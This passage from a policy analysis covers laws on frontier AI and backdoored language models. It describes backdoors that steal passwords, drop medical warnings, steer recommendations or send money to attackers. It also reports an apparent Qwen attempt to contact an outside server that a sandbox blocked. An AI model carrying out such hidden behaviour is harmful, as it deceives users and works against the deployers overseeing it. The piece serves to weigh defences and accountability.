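The reporting rules also cover these backdoors poorly. One kind of reportable incident is an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury. If the licence lets everyone modify the model, a lawyer could argue that the attacker's change was authorised. Even if it was unauthorised, a backdoor that only stole passwords wouldn't meet this definition.

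According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the law in response to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and removing models below the computation threshold. The law states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This would have included some derivatives whose makers used far less computation than the original developer. The amended law dropped the distillation provision and adopted California's definition almost word for word. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New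 York and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says both laws could be prime targets under an executive order that directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

The table shows how these rules would usually treat each party.

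| | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a base model | Covered, with fewer duties if the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk | Must agree to give information to firms that build high-risk systems on its model | Covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Fine-tuning service | Covered for its own base model, and perhaps for customers' versions | Same as a publisher | Covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations |
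| Small fine-tuner | Almost never covered | Covered if it makes, rebrands, repurposes or substantially modifies a high-risk system | Not covered |
| Hosting site | Not the provider of models that others upload | Covered only if it does one of the same things | Not covered |
| Deployer | Not covered unless it also counts as a provider | Has duties as a deployer, and a provider's duties if it does one of the same things | Not covered |

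Official guidance covers some of the parties that these laws leave out, but it is voluntary. NIST's advice on checking downloaded data and NCSC-NZ's questions for suppliers apply to a small contractor as much as to a large laboratory. Customers could make them binding by writing them into contracts. For example, the hospital could have required its contractor to record the hash of every file it used and to name its data suppliers, which would have made the missing bleeding warning much easier to trace.

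### Who should have to do more?

Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by giving new duties to publishers, fine-tuning services, hosting sites or deployers. Requiring a party to take specific precautions is very different from making it pay for every backdoor that gets through.

#### Publishers

A publisher knows the most about how it trained the base model, and a backdoor in its weights can spread to thousands of derivatives, so it makes sense to hold the publisher responsible for what it releases. The law could also require it to sign its files, offer official compressed copies, keep its training data long enough for an investigation, and warn the public if it learns of a backdoor. Signing costs very little, but storing a large corpus could be expensive for a university group, so the storage requirement might need to depend on the publisher's size.

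Making publishers liable for backdoors that other people add is much harder to defend. The laboratory in the hospital example couldn't see or prevent the stranger's change. A small developer couldn't estimate what strangers might do with its weights and would probably stop publishing them. Users would then lose the clean base model that the best weight-level checks compare against.

#### Fine-tuning services

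The case for new duties is strongest for fine-tuning services, because the provider has the best chance of noticing and stopping a backdoor. Requiring providers to keep each training file for a fixed period would be especially useful for tracing backdoors, but it would conflict with privacy promises to customers.

A duty to catch every backdoor would be unrealistic. Even the best auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested missed about four in ten attacks. If providers had to pay for every backdoor they missed, they would reject many honest customers, especially start-ups with unusual data. Small providers might leave the market. Some customers would download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves, so no provider could check their data.

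#### Hosting sites

There are far fewer large hosting sites than publishers or deployers, so a rule for them would be easy to enforce. A site could review chat templates, verify compressed copies of popular models and remove a file when somebody presents good evidence of a backdoor. It could also record which accounts download each file and warn them if the file is later removed. These records would partly solve the problem that nobody knows who has a bad copy, but they would reduce users' privacy.

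If a model-hosting site were liable for every backdoor it failed to find, it would have good reason to remove anything suspicious, including many harmless models. Hobbyists and students would struggle to prove that their models were clean. Researchers also need to share models with known backdoors to test their detectors, so any rule would have to allow this when the models are clearly labeled.

#### Deployers

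A deployer can protect itself by limiting what the model is allowed to do, even without knowing whether the model has a backdoor or who planted it. An agent that answers customers' questions about orders doesn't need to run programs or contact unfamiliar servers. If a separate program blocks those actions, a backdoored model can't turn off the block just by giving a different answer. This is how Cohere's test environment stopped Qwen's unexplained attempt to contact a server in Beijing.

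Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $500 a day and asks an employee to approve anything larger. If the agent has a backdoor that sends money to an attacker, and the company takes ten days to notice, it loses at most $5,000. With no limit, it could lose everything in the account. But strict limits make agents less useful, and an employee who approves a hundred requests a day may stop reading them.

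Limiting a model's permissions helps much less when the harm is in what it writes. The support assistant needs permission to recommend suppliers, so limits on its actions wouldn't stop it from recommending Norden. The hospital's assistant needs permission to write letters. A simple program outside the model could add the bleeding warning to its letters whenever a patient's notes mention the painkiller, but somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

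A general duty on deployers would also be hardest on those with the least expertise. A large hospital can employ people to set permissions and write such rules, but a village clinic probably can't. If the clinic had to pay for harm caused by any backdoor in a model it downloaded, it might buy a closed service from a large company instead, and small open-weight developers would lose a customer. A rule that required only basic limits, such as no internet access for a model that drafts letters, would cost the clinic much less.
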